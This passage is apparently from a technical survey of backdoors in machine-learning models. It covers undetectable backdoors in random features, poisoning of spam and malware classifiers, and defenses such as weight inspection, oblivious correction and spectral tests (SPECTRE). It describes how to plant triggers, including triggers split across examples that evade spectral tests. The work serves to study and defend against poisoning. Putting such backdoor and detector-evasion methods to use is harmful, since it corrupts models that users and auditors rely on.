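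*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-PCA approach to pretrained image classifiers, but its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the Fourier version with ordinary numerical software. Its statistical tests detected no difference, but they do not test the hardness assumption.

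### Distant inputs with nearly the same features

All the results above assume an auditor with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a form of undetectability without this assumption. In their result, the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power can hardly tell them apart.

They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all tests, between the probability of flagging a backdoored model and the probability of flagging an honest one. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m features, the distance is at most √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound is about 0.1 for 10,000 pixels and 100 features, so a test that flags 5% of honest models would flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

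This limit is close to exact, because an efficient test nearly reaches it. The advantage is small for one model but adds up over many. An auditor with several hundred models from the same supplier, each with its own key, might notice that something was wrong. Reusing one key would be worse for the supplier, because 100 such models would give the auditor 10,000 equations that the key almost satisfies, and ordinary linear algebra would recover the key.

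The theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent standard normal numbers, has fewer outputs than inputs, and stays fixed during training.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much. Leaky ReLU activations, which scale down negative values, can satisfy this. Ordinary ReLUs set all negative values to zero and so do not.
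- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The key is a vector whose entries are all +1 or −1. Adding it to an image changes every pixel by one step but hardly changes the first layer's output. With 10,000 pixels and 100 features, a random vector of this kind typically changes each feature by about 100. The key changes each one by roughly 100/2¹⁰⁰, far below the rounding error of an ordinary computer.

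Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair of inputs a collision. They prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find one that is nearly as close, unless certain lattice problems are easy. In this example, the best known efficient method produces changes of about 10 per feature. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the key by trying every vector, but this would not prove tampering, because honest matrices also contain such vectors. A backdoored matrix tends to have slightly more of them, which accounts for the small remaining difference between the two distributions.

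Any linear layer on these features gives the two colliding inputs almost the same score. If A is the matrix and w the layer's weights, adding the key k changes the score by w·(Ak), which is practically zero for any w of reasonable size. This remains true if the client discards the supplier's top layer and trains another on newly collected labels.

A collision leaves the label unchanged, so it is not a trigger in the sense used so far. It does harm when the change to the input should have changed the output. The key gives little advantage against a single linear classifier, because anyone who has the weights can find changes that leave the score the same, such as adding words with weight zero. The proof that outsiders cannot find collisions also doesn't apply to a single score, because many different feature vectors produce the same score. The key matters more when other people rely on the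 features themselves, for example to match faces or recognize copies of an image.

In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Bogdanov and colleagues altered a picture of an ankle boot in this way. The network's outputs for the original and altered boots were much closer together than its outputs for the original and a different boot. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which a company could prove that it trained a model by producing the key. Anyone could check the key by running the model on two inputs.

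### Drawing the features in public

Both the Fourier backdoor and the collision depend on the supplier controlling the random draw. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider three ways to take that control away. The client can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

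For a linear layer on random features, the first option takes little computation. The features are just a table of random numbers, so the client can generate them from a public seed that the supplier did not choose. Anyone can then regenerate the table and check that it matches. The supplier can still train the top layer, which is the only step that might take much computation.

This doesn't stop a supplier from tampering with the top layer, where it could add excess weight to the features by any of the methods in the earlier sections. To rule that out, the client would also need a proof that the supplier trained the layer correctly, and producing one takes considerably more work than the training.

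Public randomness also does not remove the collisions, because honest matrices contain them too. It only ensures that nobody knows where they are. The Fourier backdoor is different because it requires one vector to reverse thousands of features at once, and such a vector is extremely unlikely to exist when there are enough honest features.

The remedy is less useful if the client hired the supplier for its expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder. If the supplier designs the features or learns them from its own data, the client has no standard procedure to check them against. For example, the features of a pretrained image model come from training rather than from a seed.

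### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to make a model safe without determining whether it has a backdoor. One simple method is to add random noise to the input many times and average the outputs. This fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's outputs throughout a region around that input. It has no effect on a linear score, because the noise averages out and leaves w·x.

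Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use a different idea, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs. The defender queries the model at random ordinary inputs and uses the answers to calculate what the output for the suspicious input should be, without relying on the model's own output for that input.

Suppose the true answer is a number that depends linearly on the input, and the defender wants the answer at x*. The procedure is as follows.

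1. Draw a random ordinary input x.
2. Draw another input x′ on the line from x* through x, in such a way that x′ on its own is also a random ordinary input.
3. Query the suspect model f at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the estimate in step 3 is

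(1 − λ)f(x) + λf(x′), with λ = r/(r − r′)

For example, suppose the true answer at distance r along the line is 2 + 3r, so the correct answer at x* is 2, but the supplier has planted an answer of 8 there. The defender queries the model at distances 0.9 and 0.8 and gets 4.7 and 4.4. With λ = 9, the estimate is −8 × 4.7 + 9 × 4.4 = 2, which doesn't use the planted 8.

The theorem assumes that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a convex region that extends in every direction. It also assumes that the true answers are very close to a linear function on at least 99% of inputs, and that the model is very close to the true answers on at least 99%. Then the model is close to the linear function on at least 98% of inputs, so a pair of queries goes wrong at most 4% of the time. The median is therefore reliable wherever the attacker has hidden the errors.

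The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on the number of features n. But extending the line magnifies small errors. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its boundary, so x and x′ are usually close to the far end of the line and very close to each other. This typically makes λ about as large as n. The theorem guarantees a final error of at most δ if the errors on ordinary inputs are at most δ/(20n).

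| Features | Error allowed on ordinary inputs, for a final error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00025 |
| 57 (as in Spambase) | 0.000088 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000005 |

Few real models are as accurate as the lower rows require. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues improve the result for data whose noise is random rather than malicious. They use some labelled examples to measure and subtract any bias that the attacker introduced. With n features, errors then grow in proportion to n^0.9 instead of n. For 10,000 features, that is a factor of about 4,000 instead of 10,000.

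### Why an exactly linear model comes back unchanged

Suppose the defender applies this procedure to the original spam filter, treating its score as the output. The score is w·x + b everywhere, including for emails with the trigger. Any two points on a line through x* then give exactly w·x* + b, and so does the median. The correction would therefore leave a weight of 6 on "feldspar" unchanged.

The procedure removes outputs that depart from the model's otherwise linear pattern. A linear model has no such outputs, because its trigger is part of the pattern.

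This doesn't contradict the theorem. The correction leaves a linear model unchanged, so the theorem implies that any linear model that meets its conditions was already within δ of the right answer everywhere in the region. The conditions rule out a working trigger because they require the model to be accurate and ordinary inputs to fill the region evenly. If the values of "feldspar" were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an excess weight of 6 would change a typical score by about 1.7, and the model would fail the accuracy check.

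The defender can check accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but generally has to assume that the data have the right distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues say this is the only security assumption they need, because the data come from nature rather than from the attacker. Ordinary mail violates this assumption because words like "feldspar" are so rare. An accuracy check would therefore miss the excess weight on them, and the theorem offers no protection.

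The theorem also doesn't fit the spam filter because it concerns numerical answers that are nearly linear in the input, whereas the true answer for an email is one of two labels. For labels, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have a separate method, which covers rules such as shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of features matter, then estimates their weights from labelled data. But it assumes that each feature is active in half of all inputs, independently of the others, which again rules out rare words.

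The correction can still help against a backdoor in random features. Such a model is not linear in the raw input, so the defender can query it at ordinary inputs and ignore its output at the triggered input. This works only if the true answer is nearly linear in the raw input and the model reproduces it very accurately. In that case, the client had little need for random features. Applying the correction to the cosines would not help, because the top layer is exactly linear in them.

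## Telling a planted weight from an honest rare feature

When the features are fixed and known, as in the original spam filter, a one-word trigger needs a large weight on a rare word. But honest training can also put large weights on rare words, so an auditor who finds such a weight still has to decide whether someone planted it.

### An inspection test for the spam filter

Suppose the supplier trained the filter on 10,000 emails with an L2 penalty and λ = 1, as in the poisoning example. Spam scores are distributed as before, and legitimate scores have the same spread around a mean of 3. The auditor has 200,000 clean, labelled emails.

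The auditor starts by ranking the words by weight against frequency. The one-word formula is a special case of a condition that every weight meets after training:

λwᵢ = sum of (label − predicted probability) over the training emails that contain word i

where the label is 1 for legitimate mail and 0 for spam. No term is larger than 1 in size, so a weight of 6 requires at least six training emails with the word. Clean mail would supply only about one with "feldspar". A useful quantity for the ranking is therefore λ|wᵢ|/(Npᵢ), where N is the number of training emails. It is 6 for "feldspar" and 0.0012 for "meeting", if "meeting" occurs in 10% of mail. A value above 1 means that the training set contained the word more often than clean mail would predict. An auditor who doesn't know λ or N can compare each weight with those of equally frequent words.

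Next, the auditor splits the clean mail into 20 samples of 10,000 and trains an honest filter on each. For every word, the auditor subtracts its average weight in the honest filters from its weight in the suspect filter, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the honest weights. That standard deviation is about 0.11 for words as rare as "feldspar" if they occur equally often in spam and legitimate mail.

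The cut-off has to allow for 10,000 comparisons. If honest weights followed a bell curve, about 27 honest words would lie more than three standard deviations from the average. A cut-off of 4.6 standard deviations would reduce the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. This assumes that the auditor has a good estimate of the standard deviation, for instance from pooling words of similar frequency. If the auditor estimated it separately for each word, the cut-off would be about 6.4 with 20 reference filters and 36 with five.

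Honest weights on rare words do not follow a bell curve, however. A word that occurs in a single training email gets a weight of only about 0.05 if the other words give that email a typical score on the correct side. If they put the email clearly on the wrong side, the weight can exceed 0.5, which is roughly the test's cut-off. About 0.3% of emails are that far on the wrong side, so if 3,000 of the 10,000 words are as rare as "feldspar", the test will flag roughly ten honest ones.

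A planted weight of 6 is easy to tell from honest weights because it is more than 50 standard deviations from the average. A ten-word trigger with a weight of 0.6 on each word is harder to identify, because a similar number of honest words also cross the cut-off. The words of a fifteen-word trigger with a weight of 0.4 on each all stay below the cut-off.

Finally, the auditor sets the flagged weights to zero and measures how much clean accuracy falls. For a single rare word, the drop is little help in judging whether someone planted the weight, because deleting "feldspar" can change only about one label in 10,000 wherever its weight came from. The measurement does show that deleting the words has little effect on accuracy. Thirty words that each occur in at most 0.028% of emails can change at most 0.84% of labels, so the auditor may decide to delete them all without investigating any.

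### When an honest word gets the same weight

Suppose the rare word "remittal" is a genuine sign of spam. It appears in all of fifty phishing emails that imitate office mail so well that their other words give them a score of 4. Training gives "remittal" a weight of −6.0, by the same calculation that gave "feldspar" a weight of 6.0 after fifty poisoned emails. A test based on the size of the weight can't distinguish the two words. The sign helps here, because an auditor who worries only about spam getting through can ignore negative weights.

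The sign does not help with a ceramics supplier's newsletters. They are full of discounts and exclamation marks, so their other words give them a score of −4, but they are labeled "legitimate" because the recipients asked for them. The training set includes fifty that contain "feldspar", because one of the mailboxes belongs to a pottery. The number of emails, the score from the other words and the labels are the same as in the poisoning attack, so the weight on "feldspar" is again 6.0. If a spammer had copied the newsletters word for word, the two training sets would be identical, and no test that uses only the weights and the training data could tell the attack from the honest case.

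Heavy weights on honest words are uncommon. A rare word gets one when it corrects mistakes that the rest of the filter makes. If the newsletters read like ordinary legitimate mail, with a score of 3 from their other words, "feldspar" would get a weight of only 0.95. But planted words may be much rarer. If one filter in 100 has a planted word and the average filter has two honest words with heavy weights, only about 0.5% of the heavily weighted words are planted.

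Fresh labelled mail can settle the question. Suppose an email contains "feldspar" and its other words contribute a score of −4. If the weight of 6 is honest, the email should have about an 88% chance of being legitimate, as the filter estimates. If someone planted the weight, the chance is only 1.8%. One such email that turns out to be spam therefore favours planting by about 8 to 1, and three favour it by about 560 to 1. The word appears about twenty times in the auditor's 200,000 emails, so the auditor only needs to search for it and check the labels of those few emails. Emails that would look legitimate without the word provide little evidence.

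If the word never occurs in fresh mail, there is nothing there to check, but an auditor with the training set can look at where the examples containing the word came from. Fifty newsletters from a known company are more reassuring than fifty messages from new accounts, though a patient attacker can also set up a company. A person can also judge whether the word makes sense. A ceramics supplier has an obvious reason to write about feldspar, but a heavy weight on a random string of letters is much harder to explain.

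Deleting the word without checking can badly hurt a few users. The newsletters' scores would fall from 2 to −4, and the pottery would stop receiving them. Overall accuracy would hardly change.

### Features that cancel noise

People can misjudge a feature that has a heavy weight for a reason unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, written for researchers who use classifiers to find which parts of the brain are involved in a task. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1, even though the second sensor records no brain signal.

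The irrelevant feature can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on feature 1, and both have a mean of zero on feature 2. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. For normally distributed data, the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the means:

Σ⁻¹(3, 0) = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3)/0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

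Feature 2 gets twice the weight of feature 1, although by itself it does not help predict the class. The classifier is right 93% of the time with feature 1 alone and 99% of the time with both.

A suppressor in the spam filter could look like a trigger. Suppose an internet forum forwards spam and legitimate mail in equal amounts and adds a footer containing "winner" and "Forumware" to every message. In other mail, "winner" is evidence of spam and its weight of −2.5 is accurate, but in the footer it isn't evidence either way. With enough examples, training gives "Forumware" a weight of about 2.5 to cancel it. If few emails come from the forum, "Forumware" is a rare word with a large weight, even though it appears equally often in spam and legitimate mail. A spammer who adds "Forumware" without the rest of the footer gains about 2.5 points, even though nobody planted the weight.

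Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at each feature's covariance with the model's score instead of its weight. In their two-feature example, with weights of 1 and 2, the covariance within each class is 1.02 − 0.60 = 0.42 for feature 1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for feature 2. Dividing a word's covariance with the score by the word's variance gives the difference in average score between emails with and without the word. The difference is about 6 for a planted "feldspar" and close to zero for "Forumware", so the check distinguishes the two words.

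The check also fails to flag the earlier paired trigger, "terms" without "conditions", whose planted weights change the difference in average score by only about 0.007. In both cases one weight cancels another on ordinary mail, and the covariance with the score cannot show whether the cancellation serves a purpose.

Honest reference filters can help here. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors and found heavy weights in an area without signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that a significance test would have confirmed them. Reference filters trained on mail from the forum would likewise have a heavy weight on "Forumware", so the inspection test would not flag it. But suppressor weights depend on the noise in the data. Reference filters trained on mail from an office that doesn't use the forum would not need the weight, so the test would raise a false alarm.

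Regularization only partly solves the problem. In the simulation, the correlation between the weights and the signal's true pattern was 0.44 without regularization, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. Patterns calculated from covariances had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true pattern.

### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

The pottery example is a simple case of a broader argument. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) claim that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to label other animals as cats when those animals wore hats. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so it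 is unclear why a detector should flag it.

An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a small tennis ball to an ImageNet picture of a fish can make a model label the picture "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this would count as a backdoor by most definitions.

Some existing defences assume that poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in a neural network's internal features. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it. The inspection test for the spam filter assumes that honest training rarely puts a heavy weight on a rare word.

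The hats and tennis balls only illustrate the claim, but the copied newsletters prove it for an auditor who has only the filter and its training data. Newly labeled mail adds information that the training set lacks, but using it assumes that it comes from the same source as the mail the filter will handle.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues also propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input. A feature's strength at k is the average change in the model's output on examples with the feature when the number of training examples with it rises from k to k + 1.

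By the one-word formula, the first poisoned email raises the weight on "feldspar" by 0.95, but each email between the fiftieth and the hundredth adds only about 0.01. Strength is therefore high at first and falls once the model has learned the feature.

The argument for the assumption is that a trigger has little effect before poisoning and a large effect afterwards, so its strength must be high at some point in between. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one instead.

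Measuring strength directly would require knowing the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this by training many models on random subsets of the data. For each example, they fit a linear function that predicts a model's output on that example from the training examples in the model's subset. The coefficients show how much each training example affects the output on every other. Poisoned examples strongly support each other because each helps the model learn the same trigger. The defender looks for the group of examples with the greatest influence on each other, after correcting for examples that influence everything.

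They prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature with equally many examples. The required margin depends on the error of the linear predictions. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they run an approximate search many times and usually remove the 10% of examples that it selects most often.

In eight attacks on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, the poisoned models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. The defence raised this to between 83% and 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It required training 100,000 models for each attack, which takes a lot of compute for neural networks but much less for a small linear filter.

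The assumption failed at first in one of the two attacks with the most effective trigger and 5% poison. Random halves of the training set contained more than 1,200 poisoned images, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Scores based on this strength separated poisoned from clean images little better than chance with these halves, but almost perfectly with subsets of 30%. A defender who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several subset sizes.

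The method would treat "feldspar" like a planted trigger, because the pottery's newsletters make the word exactly as strong as one. This may be the right result for security, since a spammer who discovers the honest weight can exploit it too. But an auditor who wants to know whether the supplier cheated needs other evidence.

### Malware detectors

Malware detection is a practical case with far more features than the spam filter. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) attacked a linear support vector machine trained on Drebin, a collection of about 129,000 Android apps. Drebin describes each app by more than 545,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions the app requests. Testing 545,000 weights instead of 10,000 raises the cut-off in the inspection test only from 4.6 to 5.3 standard deviations. The bigger problem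 is that Drebin has four times as many features as apps, so many honest weights probably depend on a handful of apps.

Security companies often train on files from public feeds, where antivirus engines assign the labels. The attackers therefore added their trigger to harmless apps and left the correct labels in place. With a 30-feature trigger and 2% poison, the classifier caught on average only 42.9% of the triggered malware that a clean classifier would have caught. Its accuracy on files without the trigger changed by at most 0.03%. An anomaly detector run on the training data's original features found none of the poisoned apps, and checking the labels would not have helped either.

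Severi and colleagues chose a combination of features that was already common in harmless apps. A model trained on clean data already gives such features some weight towards "harmless", so the attack needs to add less weight. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (2023), Tian, Qiu and colleagues tested this kind of trigger on a neural network trained on newer Android apps. A trigger of sixteen features reduced the network's accuracy on malware to 8.6% without any poisoning, so it is largely an ordinary evasion attack.

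Their own triggers used rare features. Without poisoning, a 32-feature trigger had almost no effect. After they poisoned ten of the 120,000 harmless training apps, accuracy on malware carrying the trigger fell to 0.5%. They conclude that a feature's rarity matters far more than whether it already points towards "harmless". The inequality between trigger and covariance suggests that this also holds for linear models. If it does, the attacks that need the least poison put their weight on rare features, which the inspection test checks first. The test is less likely to catch an attacker who uses common features that honest models already favour.

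Tian and colleagues also chose harmless apps that were unlike other harmless apps. Like the newsletters that looked like spam, these correctly labelled examples add more weight when the rest of the model misclassifies them.

Comparing suspect models with reference models gave mixed results. One defence that Tian and colleagues tested learns to recognize backdoored models from a set of models trained for that purpose. It was right about 84% of the time for Windows malware detectors but only 53% of the time for Android ones, hardly better than guessing.

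They also tried deleting rare features. Keeping only the Android features that occur in at least 1% of training apps reduced their number from 1,507 to 968, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.2%. Raising the minimum to 16% left only 78 features, and accuracy was still 97.4%. Rare features therefore contributed little to average accuracy, as in the deletion step for the spam filter.

However, the gain in security was modest, and the inequality may explain why, at least for linear models. A trigger made of sixteen independent features, each present in 1% of inputs, can shift a score by 6 with a mean-square change in clean scores of only 0.022. Deleting rare features rules out the least noticeable triggers, but a somewhat longer trigger made of more common features still works.

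Deletion did help another defence, which is meant to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It had failed before, but at the 1% minimum it recovered five of the trigger's features and two that weren't part of it. Tian and colleagues added the recovered features to correctly labelled malware and trained the model further, which raised the model's accuracy on triggered malware to 96.7%.

Human judgement is harder to apply to malware than to email. Most of the features in EMBER, a standard dataset of Windows programs, are hashes that combine many properties of a file into a few numbers, so an auditor cannot tell what a heavy weight on one of them means. But attackers also find hashed features hard to control. To build working files, Severi and colleagues discarded all of them and kept only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features, including simple counts and sizes that an auditor could read.

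## Spectral tests on the training data

An auditor who has the full training set can search it for poisoned examples. Fifty spam emails with the same trigger all differ from ordinary mail in the same way, even if the trigger consists of thousands of tiny changes and makes no single weight unusual. A spectral test looks for this shared difference. It cannot detect a trigger that a supplier wrote directly into the weights, because that leaves the training data clean.

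### Finding the direction that poisoned examples share

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced the test for neural networks. The test uses a list of numbers for each example, which can be the raw features or the outputs of one of the network's layers (a learned representation).

1. Train a model on the suspect data and compute the representation of every example.
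2. Take all examples with one label and subtract their average from each.
3. Find the top singular vector, which is the direction of length 1 along which these centred examples vary most.
4. Take the dot product of each centred example with this vector and square it to get an outlier score.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. If at most a share ε of the class is poisoned, remove a share of 1.5ε.
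6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then retrain the model from scratch.

Let Δ be the difference between the average poisoned example and the average clean example in the class. If both groups have covariance matrix Σ, the class as a whole has covariance matrix

Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The second term adds variance only along Δ. If it adds enough, the top singular vector turns towards Δ and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. With ε = 5%, the mean of the poisoned examples is nineteen times as far from the class mean as the mean of the clean examples.

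Tran and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10. The three largest singular values for clean pictures of birds were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After they added pictures of planes with a trigger pixel and the label "bird", the values were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poisoned pictures created a new largest value and moved each of the old ones down roughly one place.

### How far apart the two groups must be

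Tran and colleagues call the two groups separable if a cut-off on the size of the projection leaves fewer than a share ε of clean examples above it and fewer than a share ε of poisoned examples below it. They prove that this holds if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

For ε = 5%, the squared distance must be at least 6σ²/ε = 120σ², so the two averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart. The bound for a finite training set has a 10 in place of the 6, which raises the distance to about 14 standard deviations.

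They describe the constants as somewhat arbitrary. Their proof also omits a factor of 1 − 2ε. With the factor restored, the same argument needs a constant of 5.99 at ε = 5%, so 6 is just enough, but at ε = 10% it needs about 7.4.

The condition guarantees separation for distributions of any shape, so it is much stricter than most data require. If the CIFAR-10 measurements used 500 poisoned images per class, as the paper's plots do, the squared distance was about 16σ² for the birds and 32σ² for a similar experiment with cats, both below the 66σ² needed to meet the condition. The test still removed all but seven of the 500 poisoned images from the birds and all of them from the cats.

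### Why one trigger word is too small a change

A one-word trigger falls far short of the condition on the spam filter's raw features. Suppose 5% of the emails labelled "legitimate" are spam with "feldspar" added. The average value of that feature is about 0 in the clean emails and 1 in the poisoned ones, so the trigger contributes 1 to the squared distance. The variance of "please" is 0.21, so σ² is at least 0.21 and the condition requires a squared distance of at least 25.

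The poisoned emails also differ from legitimate mail because they are spam. But a word that is ten percentage points more common in spam adds 0.01 to the squared distance, so even 200 such words add only 2.

The condition is stricter than necessary, so we also compare the variances directly. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the variance of "feldspar", which is far less than the variance of "please". The top singular vector therefore points towards common words. If "please" had the largest variance and words were independent, the test would delete emails for containing "please". The spammer would have to poison 30% of the class before "feldspar" varied as much as "please".

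Tran and colleagues had the same difficulty with images. When they applied the test directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect, even after they turned off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger.

Triggers also work best for poisoners in low-variance directions, where an unwhitened test is least likely to detect them. Flynn and colleagues observed this in ResNet-18 too when they used different principal directions of the image data as triggers.

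### What whitening changes

After whitening with the covariance matrix of clean examples, common words no longer dominate. If poisoned examples differ from clean ones only by the trigger t, the largest eigenvalue of the whitened class's covariance matrix (its variance along the top singular vector) is

1 + ε(1 − ε) · tᵀΣ⁻¹t

and all the others are 1. With ε = 1% and a squared Mahalanobis norm of 3,600, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.0099 × 3,600, or about 37. Fifty poisoned emails among 5,000 legitimate ones make up almost exactly 1%.

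The value 3,600 is the earlier minimum for M = 6 and τ² = 0.01. The same whitened length that lets a trigger leave clean scores almost unchanged makes the poisoned emails visible. (The test uses the covariance of legitimate mail alone. If that is half of all mail, the squared norm could be as low as 1,800, which still gives an eigenvalue of about 19.)

The number of features in the trigger does not matter. The earlier pattern of 10,000 small changes also has a squared whitened length of 3,600, so it produces the same eigenvalue of 37 even though no single weight looks unusual. For "terms" without "conditions", the squared length is 5,000 and the eigenvalue is about 50. In both cases, the training set contains evidence that an auditor would miss by reading weights one at a time.

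Rescaling each feature separately is not enough for paired words. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), which studies poisoned example posts about health in a language model's prompt, scales each dimension of the text embeddings to unit variance before computing singular vectors. In the spam filter, this scaling would reduce the squared length of the change from adding "terms" to only 11, so 1% poison would add 0.11 to the variance. Because the two words almost always occur together, the unit-length direction that weights them equally would have a variance of about 2, which would hide the poison. Full whitening also uses the covariances between features.

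Whitening doesn't show who added the emails to the training data. A trigger can be an ordinary feature, so the pottery's fifty legitimate newsletters would raise the largest eigenvalue just as fifty poisoned emails do.

### Estimating clean covariance from poisoned data

A defender cannot whiten the poisoned class with its own covariance matrix, because that would set every eigenvalue to 1, including the one the poison raised. The defender needs either separate clean data or a way to estimate the clean covariance despite the poison.

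*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first projects the representations onto their top k singular vectors. It then estimates the clean mean and covariance with a robust estimator, designed to limit the influence of a small share of bad examples, and uses them to whiten the whole class.

SPECTRE also changes the outlier score. An attacker can give different groups of poisoned images different trigger pixels, then use all the pixels together at test time. The poison then spreads over several directions, and a score based only on the top one misses part of it. SPECTRE instead weights every direction by an exponential function of its extra variance. If one eigenvalue is 37 and the rest are 1, the top direction gets about 55 times the weight of any other. A second poisoned direction with an eigenvalue of 19 would get about 7 times the weight of a direction with an eigenvalue of 1.

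The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean pictures of deer and 62 to 500 poisoned images. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining for some of the attacks that put trigger pixels on pictures of trucks.

| Poisoned images | Trigger | No defence | Original spectral test | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One pixel | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | One pixel | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
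| 125 | One pixel | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | Three pixels, split between groups | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original test made the attack more effective because it removed clean images and left the poison in place. Hayase and colleagues found that the poison often lay in low-variance directions, even in learned representations. They also tried attacks with correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE removed all the poison in all nine cases, while the original test removed none in four.

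In contrast, Tran and colleagues found that their test usually worked with 250 poisoned images. Both groups trained similar networks on CIFAR-10 but used different triggers and pairs of classes, so the original test's success seems to depend heavily on the attack.

The evidence for SPECTRE at the time was experimental. The theorem behind its estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of features and ε is the poisoned fraction. With 4,096 features per image and 5% poison, it would require nearly seven billion images per class, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 features, it would require about four million. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved, in a simplified setting, that SPECTRE can keep a model from learning a backdoor when a second model is trained from scratch on the filtered data.

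SPECTRE's results also depended on k. With k fixed at 20, it removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, because the trigger's direction can lie outside the top 20. With k = 100, it removed 87% on average but only 4% in the worst case, because some of the extra directions contained extreme clean examples. Choosing k separately for each dataset raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

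Splitting a trigger between groups is even easier with a linear filter. Suppose a spammer poisons seven emails and puts a different rare word in each. By the one-word formula with λ = 1 and r = −4, each word gets a weight of 0.95. Together, the seven words add about 6.7 to the score of a later spam email that contains them all, and more than 99% of such spam gets through. The poisoned emails share no trigger word, so a spectral test finds no trigger direction. The weights are more informative, since 0.95 is above the inspection test's cut-off of about 0.5, but that test would also flag about ten words the spammer didn't plant.

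### Sampling noise when there are many features

The calculation so far gave every clean direction a variance of exactly 1. In a finite sample, some directions vary more than others by chance. For n examples with d whitened features, the largest clean eigenvalue is close to

(1 + √(d/n))²

when both numbers are large. Poison that adds θ to one true eigenvalue changes the largest sample eigenvalue noticeably only if

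θ > √(d/n)

Above this threshold, the sample eigenvalue is close to (1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)). Below it, the largest eigenvalue is about the same with and without poison. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) proves this for normally distributed complex data. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) covers real-valued data and does not require a normal distribution. In its simulation with 1,000 features and 2,000 samples, true eigenvalues of 3 and 4 appeared as 3.78 and 4.59, close to the predicted 3.75 and 4.67.

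With 10,000 words and 5,000 legitimate emails, d/n is 2. The clean eigenvalues reach about 5.8, and poison must add more than 1.4 to be visible. Fifty poisoned emails with a squared trigger length of 3,600 add about 36, so the sample eigenvalue is about 39. But fifteen poisoned emails with a squared trigger length of 360 add only 1.1, and the largest eigenvalue stays near 5.8.

Rare words make the background noisier than this theory predicts. A word with p = 0.0001 will occur, on average, in 0.5 of 5,000 emails. If 3,000 words are that rare, about five of them will occur in four or more emails by chance, which gives each a whitened variance of at least 8. An auditor should therefore set the cut-off by running the test on clean samples of the same size.

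The threshold also explains why SPECTRE benefits from using fewer dimensions. With 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones and all 4,096 dimensions, the poisoned images must lie about 6 standard deviations from the clean average to raise the largest eigenvalue. With 100 dimensions, 2.4 standard deviations is enough if the trigger's direction is among the 100.

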